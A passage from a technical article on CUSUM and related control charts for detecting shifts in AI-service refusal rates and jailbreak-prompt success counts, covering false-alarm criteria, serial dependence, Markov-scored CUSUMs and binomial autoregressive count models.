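With 10,000 independent outcomes a day, the example chart has a 29% chance of a false alarm on its first day and a 50% chance of one within about 20,300 requests, or two days. It has only a 3% chance of running for ten days without one.

One false alarm a year at that volume requires an average run length of 3.65 million. The run length grows almost in proportion to e^h, so the threshold h can be found by scaling up from the exact value. The table shows the results for four volumes of traffic, all with a baseline of 1% and a rise to 2.5%. The thresholds and delays are approximate.

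| Outcomes per day | Run length for one false alarm a year | Threshold in points | Requests to detect the rise | Time to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73,000 | 379 | 640 | 3.2 days |
| 1,000 | 365,000 | 483 | 840 | 20 hours |
| 10,000 | 3.65 million | 634 | 1,120 | 2.7 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 365 million | 935 | 1,700 | 2.4 minutes |

At 10,000 outcomes a day, reducing false alarms from one every three days to one a year adds about an hour and a half to the detection delay. If its outcomes are independent, a busy service therefore has little reason to accept frequent false alarms from a single chart. A team that runs 200 jailbreak prompts a night is much less able to reduce false alarms without a long delay, because it collects outcomes more slowly.

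An average of one false alarm a year still means a 63% chance of at least one in a given year. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an average run length of 19.5 years.

The exponential rule describes CUSUM and similar charts, but it does not follow from the average run length alone. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, stresses that the criterion limits only a mean and allows false alarms to cluster early. For example, a rule could toss a coin before monitoring starts and raise the alarm at the first request on heads or at request 58,497 on tails. Its average run length would also be 29,249. CUSUM can't behave like this, because the inequality in the proof above also shows that the probability of a false alarm by request n is at most n/e^h. Ramdas proves the same kind of limit for every rule built on an e-detector, a class of statistics that includes the Shiryaev–Roberts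 sum.

A head start makes some false alarms come earlier, with little effect on the average run length. Starting the example chart at 160 shortens the average run length by only 5%. But the sum then takes around 360 requests to first return to zero, and the chance of a false alarm before it does is about 6%, compared with roughly 1% over the same number of requests without the head start.

The conversion to calendar time also gives operators a rough check on their model. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) used a threshold with an average run length of about 180 measurements and calculated a 28% chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements. The alarm sounded that early for 39% of the patients who survived. With a stricter threshold, the calculated chance was 5% and the observed share was 23%. The study concludes that potassium levels change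 in survivors too. That may be right, but a model that understated the ordinary variation in these patients would have produced the same excess. If a safety team's chart sounds four times as often as calculated, the team likewise can't tell from the excess alone whether outcomes have shifted or the model understates their ordinary variation.

### Three ways to limit false alarms

An average run length suits an operator who investigates each alarm and then restarts the chart. As Xie and colleagues note, its reciprocal is then the long-run rate of false alarms, which determines how much staff time false alarms take up. The detection delay also stays the same however long monitoring has lasted. The drawback is that a false alarm is certain eventually, as *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) notes for repeated independent tests.

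If an alarm would lead to something drastic, such as withdrawing a model from the market, the operator may prefer to cap the probability of ever raising a false one, say at 5%. A fixed threshold can't do this. *High Probability Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon* (2024) uses a CUSUM whose threshold rises with the logarithm of the elapsed time:

$$h_n=\ln\frac{\zeta(r)\,n^r}{\delta},\qquad r>1,$$

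where δ is the permitted probability and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2^r + 1/3^r + …. The threshold in effect divides δ among all possible starting points, with less for each later one, so that the shares add up to no more than δ.

Capping the total probability of a false alarm makes late changes slower to detect. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) proves that no procedure with such a cap can avoid a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, even if it is given the distributions before and after the change. This is because the total must cover an unlimited number of days, so the share left for any one day must shrink, and a smaller share requires stronger evidence. But logarithms grow slowly, and in the paper's tests on simulated data and corrupted images, the delay of its own detector hardly increased as the change came later. After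 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations, the detector was two to five times as fast as earlier methods of its kind.

Lai proposed a limit between these two. Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025), in *Change, dependence, and discovery*, set out his criterion, which caps the probability of a false alarm in every window of m observations:

$$\sup_{k\ge1}\ \mathrm{P}_\infty(k\le T<k+m)\le\alpha.$$

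A team could use this criterion to promise at most a 5% chance of a false alarm on any given day. The coin-tossing rule doesn't meet it, because it has a 50% chance of a false alarm on day one. A 5% cap on every day also implies an average run length of at least 9.5 days, but an average run length alone doesn't limit the chance of a false alarm on any particular day. Lai showed that a CUSUM restricted to the latest m starting points satisfies the criterion if its threshold is ln(2m/α). For 10,000 outcomes a day and α = 5%, that threshold is 12.9, or 844 points. This is again a cautious bound. By the exponential approximation, an average run length of 195,000 outcomes is enough, which requires a threshold of only about 442 points.

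The table compares these limits for 10,000 outcomes a day and a rise from 1% to 2.5% that comes after a year.

| Limit on false alarms | Requests to detect the rise | Time |
|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance on any one day | 760 | 1.8 hours |
| One a year on average | 1,120 | 2.7 hours |
| At most a 5% chance in a year | 1,490 | 3.6 hours |
| At most a 5% chance ever (r = 1.1) | 2,660 | 6.4 hours |

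The last figure is somewhat too high, because it comes from a cautious formula while the others use the chart's actual run lengths. Even so, the strictest limit delays detection by less than five hours compared with the loosest. For a change of this size in a busy service, the operator can choose the limit based on what response an alarm will trigger. With 200 prompts a night, however, moving from the loosest limit to the strictest would increase the detection time from about one and a half nights to about ten and a half.

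For a CUSUM on independent outcomes, the average run length and the window probability give the same information, since the exponential formula converts one into the other. Pollak and Tartakovsky therefore call the average run length an exhaustive measure of false alarms. Their argument depends on the run lengths being exponentially distributed, so an operator who doubts this should limit the window probability directly.

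## What does serial dependence do to the alarm, and how can CUSUM be corrected for it?

The +60/−1/320 chart averages 29,249 requests between false alarms only if every request has a 1% chance of refusal, regardless of what happened just before it. When one refusal makes the next more likely, that figure no longer holds, even if the long-run refusal rate is still 1%.

The simplest model of such a stream is the two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a one depends on the previous outcome and on nothing earlier. Mousavi and Reynolds describe it with two numbers, the long-run rate p and the autocorrelation ρ between one outcome and the next. The chance of a one after a zero is then

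$$p_{01}=p(1-\rho),$$

and the chance of a one after a one is

$$p_{11}=1-(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

The difference between these two conditional rates is ρ. In the invented conversation from the first section, they were 1% and 80%, so ρ was 0.79. When ρ = 0, the two rates are equal and the outcomes are independent. For rare outcomes, ρ can be only slightly negative, because at a rate of 1% a value below about −0.01 would make p11 negative.

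### More false alarms at the same rate

Dependence doesn't change how many refusals arrive in the long run, only how they are spaced. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.50, refusals come in runs that average two, and the gaps between runs are correspondingly longer. Counts over any stretch of traffic therefore vary more. Outcomes k requests apart have a correlation of ρ^k, and adding up all these correlations gives the variance of the number of ones in a long stretch of n requests:

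$$n\,p(1-p)\,\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The last factor is 1.5 for ρ = 0.20 and 3 for ρ = 0.50. CUSUM raises an alarm when ones are unusually dense, so the extra variation produces extra alarms.

Mousavi and Reynolds calculated how many, using the same kind of equations as for independent outcomes. But the state now includes the previous outcome as well as the sum, which doubles the number of equations from 320 to 640. The long-run rate is 1% in every row of the table.

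| ρ | Chance of a one after a zero | Chance of a one after a one | Average run length, design rate 2.5% | Average run length, design rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 29,249 | 29,051 |
| 0.05 | 0.95% | 5.95% | 18,465 | 15,784 |
| 0.10 | 0.90% | 10.9% | 12,661 | 9,972 |
| 0.20 | 0.80% | 20.8% | 6,988 | 5,108 |
| 0.50 | 0.50% | 50.5% | 2,271 | 1,663 |

At 1,000 requests a day, false alarms on the 2.5% chart rise from one a month to one a week at ρ = 0.20, and to one every two or three days at ρ = 0.50. Even ρ = 0.05 shortens the run length by more than a third, and few people would notice that much dependence in a log, because 94% of refusals would still be followed by an answer. The 4% chart is affected more because fewer ones trigger an alarm, so a short run of ones moves it further towards its threshold. A Shewhart chart that alarms at five or more ones in a batch of 100 is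 no safer, since its run length falls from 29,135 to 6,000 at ρ = 0.20.

The damage also grows with the threshold. With independent outcomes, the run length increases in proportion to e^h. In the two-state chain, it increases like e^{θh}, where θ is the positive solution of

$$1+\rho\,e^{\theta(a+b)}=(1-p_{01})\,e^{\theta b}+p_{11}\,e^{\theta a}$$

and a and b are the chart's scores for a one and a zero. For ρ = 0 the solution is 1. For the example chart it is about 0.60 at ρ = 0.20 and 0.29 at ρ = 0.50. An operator with 10,000 outcomes a day who raised the threshold to 634 points, expecting one false alarm a year, would at ρ = 0.20 get one roughly every two weeks. That is about 25 times too many, whereas the 320-point chart sounds only about four times too often. The quieter an operator wants the chart to be, the more a wrong assumption of independence costs.

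These are calculations for a model, and they leave open how large ρ is in any real stream of refusals.

### Scoring each outcome by the one before it

One remedy is to keep the ordinary scores and raise the threshold until the average run length returns to its intended value. At ρ = 0.20, raising the threshold from 320 to 407 points brings the average to 16,830. But the ordinary scores still mismeasure the evidence, because they give the fifth consecutive refusal as much weight as the first.

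Mousavi and Reynolds also derive their scores from the log-likelihood ratio. In a Markov chain, the probability of a whole stream is the product of each outcome's probability given the one before, so the logarithms of the ratios still add up. Each score now depends on both the previous outcome and the current one, which gives four scores instead of two. The values below are for ρ = 0.20, a baseline rate of 1% and a design rate of 2.5%.

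| Previous outcome | Present outcome | Score | Value | In points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $\ln\frac{1-p_1(1-\rho)}{1-p_0(1-\rho)}$ | −0.0122 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | $\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$ | 0.916 | +75 |
| 1 | 0 | $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ | −0.0153 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | $\ln\frac{1-(1-p_1)(1-\rho)}{1-(1-p_0)(1-\rho)}$ | 0.056 | +5 |

The resulting chart, the Markov CUSUM, still restarts its sum at zero and sounds the alarm at a threshold. A one after a zero scores what it would if outcomes were independent, because the factor 1 − ρ appears in both probabilities and cancels. A one after a one scores almost nothing, so the chart mainly counts how often runs begin, and their length has little effect. For example, if ρ stays at 0.20 while the refusal rate rises from 1% to 2.5%, the chance of a repeat refusal rises only from 20.8% to 22%.

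The points are the scores multiplied by 82 and rounded to whole numbers, which makes the chart a Markov chain that can be solved exactly. With an alarm at 341 points, its average run length is 16,814. Mousavi and Reynolds checked the rounding against 100 million simulated runs of the unrounded chart and found no practically important difference.

In the stream from the second section, refusals occur at requests 40, 111, 121, 126, 138, 141 and 149. No two are adjacent, so each scores 75 in the Markov chart, which raises the alarm at request 141, when its sum reaches 354. The ordinary chart, with its threshold raised to 407, has only 327 points by request 149. If the seven refusals came in a row, the ordinary chart would add 420 points and raise the alarm, while the Markov chart would add only 105, with 75 for the first refusal and 5 for each of the other six.

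### How much faster it is

To compare the two remedies fairly, Mousavi and Reynolds set the thresholds so that both charts had nearly the same run length. The delays below are measured in requests and averaged, for a rate that rises after the chart has been running for a long time. Both charts have a design rate of 2.5%.

| True rate | ρ = 0.05, ordinary | ρ = 0.05, Markov | ρ = 0.20, ordinary | ρ = 0.20, Markov |
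|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no change) | 16,978 | 16,870 | 16,830 | 16,821 |
| 1.5% | 2,351 | 2,196 | 2,956 | 2,394 |
| 2.5% | 473.3 | 448.0 | 625.5 | 509.5 |
| 5% | 139.8 | 135.2 | 184.2 | 155.4 |
| 10% | 57.7 | 57.9 | 76.0 | 66.9 |
| 30% | 17.5 | 19.9 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 14.0 | 13.1 | 18.4 |
| 90% | 5.7 | 13.0 | 7.2 | 27.5 |

At the design rate, the Markov chart shortens the delay by about 5% when ρ = 0.05 and about 19% when ρ = 0.20. The reduction is similar for a rarer outcome. With a baseline of 0.1% and ρ = 0.20, the Markov chart takes 1,531 requests to detect a rise to 0.4%, while the ordinary chart takes 1,940. These reductions are worthwhile, but smaller than the reduction from using CUSUM instead of a batch rule. A Shewhart chart on batches of 100, with the same run length as in the table, takes 1,352 requests to detect the rise to 2.5% at ρ = 0.20. A team that cannot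 model its dependence can therefore keep most of the benefit by using an ordinary CUSUM with a higher threshold, provided it knows ρ well enough to set that threshold.

The ordinary chart detects very large shifts faster than the Markov chart. At ρ = 0.20 the Markov chart slows down as the refusal rate rises, taking 18.4 requests to sound the alarm at a rate of 50% and 27.5 at 90%. This is because when almost every request is refused, nearly every refusal follows another one and scores only 0.056. Mousavi and Reynolds consider such shifts unlikely to matter in most applications. They are more plausible in software, since a faulty update can make a system refuse almost everything. But at these rates the ordinary chart is at most about twenty requests faster, and a simple count alongside the CUSUM would catch the failure. An alarm that sounds as soon as it counts six refusals in a batch of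 100 requests takes 6.6 requests at a refusal rate of 90%.

### When the runs get longer

The Markov CUSUM assumes that ρ is known and that the change does not affect it. A later section covers the difficulty of estimating ρ. Assuming that ρ stays the same is a problem even when the estimate is perfect.

Suppose an update leaves the chance of a refusal after an answer at 0.8%, but raises the chance of a refusal after a refusal from 20.8% to 68.8%. The long-run refusal rate rises from 1% to 2.5%, which is the shift both charts were designed to detect, and ρ rises from 0.20 to 0.68. The ordinary chart climbs by an average of 0.525 points per request, as it would for any other rise to 2.5%. The Markov chart keeps falling, by an average of 0.30 points per request instead of the 0.39 before the update, because runs of refusals start no more often than before and their extra length adds almost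 nothing to its score. It could miss a change like this for a very long time.

The log-likelihood ratio between two Markov chains still drifts down before a change and up after it, as *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* (2025) explains, but only for the change it was built to detect. For the update just described, the right scores are +1.20 for a refusal after a refusal, −0.93 for an answer after a refusal, and zero for anything after an answer, so only outcomes that follow a refusal would affect the chart.

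The choice of chart therefore depends on how the system is likely to fail. A classifier that becomes stricter about first requests starts more runs, while a fault in how the system handles a conversation's history makes the runs longer. The dissertation *GLR Control Charts for Monitoring Correlated Binary Processes* develops two kinds of chart for cases where both p and ρ may shift. One combines two CUSUMs tuned to different shifts. The other, a generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) chart, estimates the new p and ρ from the data instead of fixing them in advance, and it performed better overall.

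### Lai's theorem for dependent data

Beating the ordinary chart in a table doesn't make the Markov CUSUM optimal. Moustakides's theorem covers only independent outcomes. For dependent data there is a weaker result, which Tze Leung Lai proved in 1998 and which reaches well beyond the two-state chain. It concerns a CUSUM whose scores use conditional probabilities given everything observed so far:

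$$L_t=\ln\frac{f_1(X_t\mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1})}{f_0(X_t\mid X_1,\dots,X_{t-1})}.$$

Here f0 is the probability of the outcome before the change and f1 is its probability after the change. The Markov CUSUM is the special case in which these probabilities depend only on the previous outcome. Lai recalls in *Sequential Analysis* that this extension was easy to write down, but that whether Lorden's optimality result still held for it had been an open problem.

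Tartakovsky and colleagues set out the conditions. After the change, the average score per observation must settle down to some positive number I. This replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the speed at which evidence accumulates. The evidence must also be unlikely to build up appreciably faster than I over a long stretch, whatever the data looked like before the change. Under these two conditions, no rule with an average run length of at least γ can have a worst-case delay much below (ln γ)/I when γ is large. The last condition rules out the opposite problem. Starting from any moment after the change, and after any history, the evidence must be unlikely to build up appreciably more slowly than I. If it holds as well, CUSUM with threshold ln γ achieves that limit:

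$$\text{worst-case delay}\ \sim\ \frac{\ln\gamma}{I}\qquad\text{as }\gamma\to\infty.$$

This is first-order optimality. As with Lorden's result, the ratio of CUSUM's delay to the best possible delay approaches 1 only in the limit.

The two-state chain satisfies these conditions, because the only part of the history before a change that affects later outcomes is whether the last outcome was a zero or a one. In the example, I is about 0.0080 per request with independent outcomes, 0.0062 at ρ = 0.20 and 0.0039 at ρ = 0.50. It falls roughly in proportion to 1 − ρ, since a run of refusals provides little more information than its first refusal. No chart can therefore avoid all of the delay that dependence causes. The formula is as poor a forecast of the delay itself as before. For γ = 16,821 and ρ = 0.20, it gives about 1,560 requests, three times the average in the table.

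Lai's conditions are strict because they must hold whatever the history. *On Asymptotic Optimality in Sequential Changepoint Detection* (2015) notes that they fail for many Markov models of interest, including hidden Markov models, where the data depend on an unobserved state. For instance, if the data are unbounded measurements instead of zeros and ones, a single extreme value just before the change can make the next scores very large. In *Asymptotically optimal pointwise and minimax quickest change-point detection for dependent data* (2015), Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky replace the worst history with an average over histories. They prove that the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is then optimal to first order, and say that essentially the same argument covers CUSUM. In exchange, they constrain the probability of a false alarm in a window of fixed length instead of the average run length.

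### The window-limited CUSUM

The Markov CUSUM needs to store only its current sum and the last outcome, because an outcome's score doesn't depend on when the change is assumed to have begun. Other models lack this property. If users take a week to adapt to a new version, for example, the probability of a refusal after the change depends on how long ago the change was. Each possible starting point then needs its own sum, so after a million requests there would be a million sums to update.

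Lai's solution is to keep only the m latest starting points:

$$W_n=\max_{n-m\le k\le n}\ \sum_{t=k}^{n}L_t.$$

The threshold h is ln(2m/α), which the last section used to cap the chance of a false alarm in any window of m requests at α. Before any change, the likelihood ratio from a given starting point has a probability of at most e^{−h} of ever reaching e^h. An alarm in a window of m requests must come from one of about 2m starting points, those inside the window and the m before it. The chance of a false alarm in that window is therefore at most about 2m·e^{−h}, and setting this equal to α gives the threshold. Like the argument for the e^h bound, this one does not assume independence.

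The window must be long enough to collect the evidence needed for an alarm. With m = 500 and α = 5%, the threshold is 9.9. After a rise from 1% to 2.5% at ρ = 0.20, 500 requests supply only about 3.1 units of evidence on average, so the chart would rarely detect the change. With m = 10,000 the threshold is 12.9, but the chart needs only about 2,100 requests on average to reach it, well within the window. Lai's theory therefore requires the window to grow at least as fast as |ln α|/I, while ln m stays small compared with |ln α|.

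The name "window-limited CUSUM" can cause confusion because *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) uses it for a method that assumes independent data and estimates the unknown rate after the change from a sliding window.

### When the e^h bound survives

The proof of the e^h bound in the last section needs the likelihood ratio of the next outcome to average 1 before any change, given everything observed so far. The Markov scores meet this requirement after either outcome. After a zero at ρ = 0.20,

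$$0.992\times\frac{0.980}{0.992}+0.008\times 2.5=0.98+0.02=1,$$

and after a one,

$$0.792\times\frac{0.975}{0.990}+0.208\times\frac{0.220}{0.208}=0.78+0.22=1.$$

The rest of the proof is unchanged. The baseline probabilities cancel, leaving the probabilities after the change, which always add up to 1. The false-alarm guarantee therefore depends only on the conditional rates before the change. A poor guess at how the system will behave after a change lengthens the detection delay but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

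The ordinary scores get these conditional rates wrong when ρ = 0.20. A request's likelihood ratio averages 0.997 after a zero and 1.30 after a one. The average over all requests is exactly 1, so checking it would not reveal the error. But high ratios cluster, and because the ratios are multiplied together, the expected likelihood ratio of a long stretch grows by about 0.9% per request instead of staying at 1.

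The bound is so cautious that, at lower thresholds, it can still hold even though serial dependence invalidates its proof. For the +60/−1/320 chart, the bound is 133 requests, while the actual run length at ρ = 0.20 is 6,988. This margin disappears at high thresholds because the bound grows like e^h and the run length grows more slowly. An operator with 10,000 outcomes a day who used the bound to get at most one false alarm a year would set h at 15.1. At ρ = 0.50, the ordinary chart would then raise a false alarm about once a week.

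Assuming too much dependence can also make false alarms more frequent. If the outcomes are independent and the operator uses the Markov scores for ρ = 0.20, the likelihood ratio averages 1.003 after a zero, and 99% of outcomes are zeros. The chart would then average only about 6,000 requests between false alarms instead of the intended 16,814. This happens because the scores assume that refusals come in runs, so refusals that follow a zero are more common than the Markov model predicts. The ordinary chart with its threshold raised to 407 would average more than 100,000 requests between false alarms but would detect shifts more slowly. When ρ is uncertain and might be zero, the raised threshold is the safer of the two corrections.

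### Longer memory

A refusal can affect more than the next outcome. If each outcome depends on the previous r outcomes, there are 2^r possible recent histories, each with its own conditional rate, so a model needs 32 rates to account for five previous outcomes and 1,024 to account for ten. The dissertation *Monitoring Markov Dependent Binary Observations* (2006) reduces this number with a Multilevel Model, in which only the time since the most recent 1 matters. The chance of a 1 is highest just after a 1 and lowest when all r previous outcomes were 0. Accounting for ten previous outcomes then takes at most eleven rates. The Markov CUSUM carries over directly, with one pair of scores for each rate.

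For a busy AI service, the larger difficulty is that the log mixes many conversations. If 200 are going on at once, consecutive turns of one conversation are about 200 requests apart. Neighbouring entries in the log are then almost independent, so an operator who estimated ρ from them would get a value close to zero and wrongly conclude that the ordinary chart was fine. The refusals would still cluster, but over a few thousand requests, and for long conversations the variance of a long count would be about as high as without the mixing. A model based on the last 200 outcomes wouldn't work, even with few rates, because it would have no record of which ones came from the same conversation.

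Lai's formula allows a simpler method because it works with any probability conditioned on the past. The operator can score each turn using the previous outcome in the same conversation, wherever that outcome appears in the log, and use a separate rate for first turns. If the rates are correct, the e^h bound holds for the mixed stream. Recording only one outcome per conversation, such as whether it contained a refusal, removes the dependence within conversations but gives the chart fewer outcomes.

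Neither method helps with dependence between conversations, as when a news story brings a week of similar requests. Such lasting conditions also make the average run length a less reliable measure. In the two-state chain, the waiting time for a false alarm is still close to exponential, but Pergamenchtchikov and Tartakovsky warn that this is not guaranteed for dependent data in general. For example, a service's traffic might be equally likely to be in a calm phase or a clustered one, each lasting months. If the average wait for a false alarm is 60,000 requests in the calm phase and 1,000 in the clustered phase, the overall average is 30,500. An exponential waiting time with that average would mean a 3% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 requests, but the actual chance is 32%.

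## How can dependent batch counts be monitored with binomial autoregressive models?

Many logs keep only totals, such as refusals per hour or the number of test prompts that worked each night. Successive totals, like successive outcomes, are often correlated. The standard model for such counts is the binomial autoregressive model, or binomial AR(1), which McKenzie introduced in 1985. Each count is out of a fixed number n and depends on the previous count.

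### Ten prompts, re-run every hour

Suppose a team re-runs the same ten jailbreak prompts every hour and records only how many worked. A prompt that worked last time works again with probability α, and one that failed now works with probability β. (This α is unrelated to the false-alarm probability of earlier sections.) Statisticians call the operation binomial thinning and write α∘X for the number left when each of X items stays with probability α. The count then follows

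$$X_t=\alpha\circ X_{t-1}+\beta\circ(n-X_{t-1}),\qquad \beta=p(1-\rho),\quad \alpha=\beta+\rho.$$

*Skewness and Staging* applies the model to people's ratings of their own distress. It compares the units to light bulbs that are each on or off, where the observer sees only how many are lit.

With a baseline rate of 5% and ρ = 0.50, β is 2.5% and α is 52.5%. These are the two conditional rates of the two-state Markov chain, and for n = 1 the model is that chain. For n = 10, the count is the sum of ten independent copies of the chain, so it has a binomial distribution in the long run. If the last count was x, the next one averages αx + β(n − x), which equals np + ρ(x − np). Any excess over the mean is therefore multiplied by ρ each hour on average, and counts k hours apart have correlation ρ^k.

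To find the probability of moving from a count of x to a count of y, let m be the number of prompts that worked both times and add up the possibilities:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_m \binom{x}{m}\alpha^m(1-\alpha)^{x-m}\binom{n-x}{y-m}\beta^{y-m}(1-\beta)^{n-x-y+m}.$$

### A CUSUM on the counts

The simplest CUSUM for counts subtracts a reference value k, which lies between the normal average count and the average after the change:

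$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+X_t-k).$$

For a rise from 5% to 30%, the average count goes from 0.5 to 3, and k = 2 is a convenient whole number between them. With a threshold of 2, a single count of four or two consecutive counts of three will raise the alarm.

As with dependent single outcomes, the current sum alone doesn't determine how long the wait for an alarm will be. Suppose the sum is at zero. If the last count was 0, the next is three or more with probability 0.16%, but if the last count was 2, the probability is 5.9%. The run length must therefore come from a Markov chain on the pair of last count and current sum. Writing N(x, s) for the expected number of further runs from count x and sum s,

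$$N(x,s)=1+\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,N\big(y,\max(0,s+y-k)\big),$$

where N is zero once the sum reaches the threshold. Only five pairs can occur before an alarm at a threshold of 2, and nine at a threshold of 3, so these systems are small enough to solve by hand. In the table, the delay is for a rise to 30% that begins when the sum is at zero.

| ρ | Threshold | Average run length | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
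| 0 | 2 | 873 runs | – |
| 0.50 | 2 | 396 runs | 4.4 runs |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1,075 runs | 5.6 runs |

A team that assumed independence would expect a false alarm every 36 days and get one every 16 or 17. Raising the threshold to 3 makes false alarms rarer than one every 36 days but delays detection by about an hour. The team can't get exactly 873 runs between false alarms with a whole-number threshold, a limitation of most charts for small counts.

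### Which counts are surprising

The likelihood-ratio form replaces X_t − k with the logarithm of the ratio of P(y | x) after the change to P(y | x) before it. The scores below are for the same ten prompts, with ρ staying at 0.50.

| Last count | Next count 0 | Next count 1 | Next count 2 | Next count 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.37 | +0.56 | +2.49 | +4.41 |
| 1 | −1.54 | −0.59 | +1.14 | +2.98 |
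| 2 | −1.71 | −0.96 | +0.02 | +1.65 |
| 3 | −1.88 | −1.21 | −0.45 | +0.54 |

A count of three is strong evidence of a shift after a count of zero but weak evidence after another three, so the two forms of CUSUM can disagree. After a zero, the counts 3, 3, 3 raise the simple chart to its threshold of 3 and add 5.49 to the likelihood-ratio chart. The counts 3, 0, 3, also after a zero, leave the simple chart at 1 but add 6.95 to the likelihood-ratio chart, because the count has twice risen from zero to three.

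If the team has kept each prompt's result, it can score every prompt separately. A count of three after a count of three might be the same three prompts, which would score −0.32, or three new ones, which would score +3.91. The +0.54 in the table combines such cases, so under the model the separate scores carry more information. But a chart of the separate scores could miss a fault confined to particular prompts if its threshold is high. If an update makes three particular prompts work every time and leaves the rest alone, scoring by prompt adds 4.41 in the first run and loses 0.32 in every later one. The simple chart gains one point per run and raises the alarm in the third. Such faults seem quite likely in software, which is a reason to run the simple chart even when per-prompt results are available.

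### What hourly totals cost

Adding outcomes into hourly totals delays alarms and discards the order in which the outcomes came. At 10,000 requests a day, about 417 arrive each hour. If half of all requests were suddenly refused, the +60/−1/320 chart would need 12 requests, or less than two minutes, to raise an alarm. An hourly total can't raise one until the hour ends, which is half an hour later on average. This wait matters less for a rise from 1% to 2.5%, which the request-by-request chart takes about 76 minutes to detect. The added delay is also slightly less than half an hour, because checking the cumulative sum less often allows a lower threshold for the same rate of false alarms.

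Hourly totals lose the order of outcomes, which matters when refusals come in runs. The Markov CUSUM gives a run much less weight than the same number of isolated refusals, but the hourly total is the same in both cases. The chart's designer can only allow for the extra variation in the totals.

### Weiß's charts

Christian Weiß has done much of the work on charts for dependent counts. In *Controlling Correlated Processes with Binomial Marginals*, he fitted the binomial AR(1) model to minute-by-minute counts of how many of 15 public computers at the University of Würzburg were in use. On an ordinary Tuesday, the occupancy rate was 38% and the autocorrelation ρ was about 0.97, because most people logged in at one minute were still logged in at the next.

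At that level of autocorrelation, Weiß's formula for the binomial AR(1) model shows that averaging 50 counts reduces the standard deviation by only 20%, compared with 86% if the counts were independent. A day of 451 counts contains about as much information on the rate as seven independent ones. A team that re-ran its prompts every minute and saw results this persistent would gain very little over running them every hour. The charts did detect one unusual Tuesday, the day after the Whitsun holiday, when there were no lectures and occupancy was 18%.

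Besides CUSUM, Weiß often uses the exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, which blends each new count with the previous average:

$$Z_t=\lambda X_t+(1-\lambda)Z_{t-1}.$$

A small λ gives a long memory, and λ = 1 gives the Shewhart chart of single counts, which quality engineers call an np-chart. The alarm sounds when Z leaves the band between a lower and an upper limit. The exact Markov-chain calculation works only if Z is rounded to a whole number at each step, because Z otherwise takes ever more fractional values. However, rounding can stop Z from responding to higher counts. With λ = 0.1 and Z at 5, for example, Z stays at 5 after any count from 5 to 9 and rises only after a count of 10 or more.

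Weiß, in *Group Inspection of Dependent Binary Processes*, gives chart designs for a setting close to spot checks of a high-volume log. The inspector counts the ones in widely spaced segments, so outcomes are dependent within a segment but nearly independent between segments. Weiß found that the run lengths of both np and EWMA charts are very sensitive to ρ, so he set the limits for each process according to its ρ. The table lists three sets of designs, with run lengths counted in segments.

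| Outcomes per segment, rate, ρ | λ = 1 | Some smoothing | More smoothing | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 10%, 0.50 | 0–17 | λ = 0.58, 1–13 | λ = 0.315, 2–10 | about 236 |
| 100, 5%, 0.25 | 0–14 | λ = 0.52, 1–10 | λ = 0.40, 2–9 | about 294 |
| 60, 9.3%, 0.32 | 0–15 | λ = 0.82, 1–14 | λ = 0.26, 3–9 | 211, 214 and 197 |

The last row comes from a real server log. Each outcome recorded whether anyone had opened a certain directory in a given minute, and each segment was an hour. In the first 66 segments, the counts had a variance of 9.7, nearly twice the 5.0 that independent minutes would produce. Weiß then monitored 44 more segments, which ran through December. Traffic visibly declined, which he attributed to people being busy with Christmas. The two charts with little or no smoothing raised no alarm, but the chart with λ = 0.26, which smoothed more, had six points below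 its lower limit. In this single series, combining counts over time had the same advantage over judging each count alone that CUSUM has for small changes.

*Monitoring a BAR(1) Process with EWMA and DEWMA Control Charts* (Anastasopoulou and Rakitzis, 2022) used simulations to compare the ordinary EWMA with a version that smooths twice, both on binomial AR(1) counts. Neither chart was better in every case, and both had difficulty detecting a fall in autocorrelation. *A Nonparametric Adaptive EWMA Control Chart for Binary Monitoring* (2026) addresses the first few samples, when long-run limits are too wide because the average still varies less than it will later. Its limits widen with the exact variance. With in-control average run lengths of 370 and 500, the chart detected moderate shifts in three to seven samples, but it assumes independent streams.

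### Counts that vary too much

The binomial AR(1) model allows each prompt's outcome to depend on its own past outcomes but not on those of other prompts. In practice, all the prompts go to the same system. If the provider sometimes routes traffic to a weaker version, many prompts become more likely to elicit unsafe responses in the same hour, and the totals vary more than they would under a binomial distribution.

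The beta-binomial AR(1) model handles this by drawing fresh values of α and β in each period from beta distributions around their usual averages. A new parameter φ, between 0 and 1, sets how much they vary. Weiß (2017), in *Binomial Models for Count Data Time Series with a Finite Range*, gives the ratio of the resulting variance to the binomial one:

$$I=1+\frac{(n-1)K}{(1/\varphi-1)(1+\rho)+K},\qquad K=1-2p(1-p)(1-\rho).$$

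With ρ = 0.50, a 5% rate and φ = 0.01, the ratio is 1.06 for ten prompts but 2.27 for 200. A common influence too weak to notice in a small test set can therefore make a chart for a large one unreliable. With 200 prompts, limits set at three binomial standard deviations would lie at two actual standard deviations, and counts would fall outside them about once in twenty runs instead of once in 370. For this reason, Rakitzis, Weiß and Castagliola (2017) designed charts for both models in *Control charts for monitoring correlated counts with a finite range*.

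A team can test for the problem on its baseline data. If the binomial AR(1) model is right, the observed variance ratio from T counts is approximately normal around 1, with variance

$$\frac{2}{T}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

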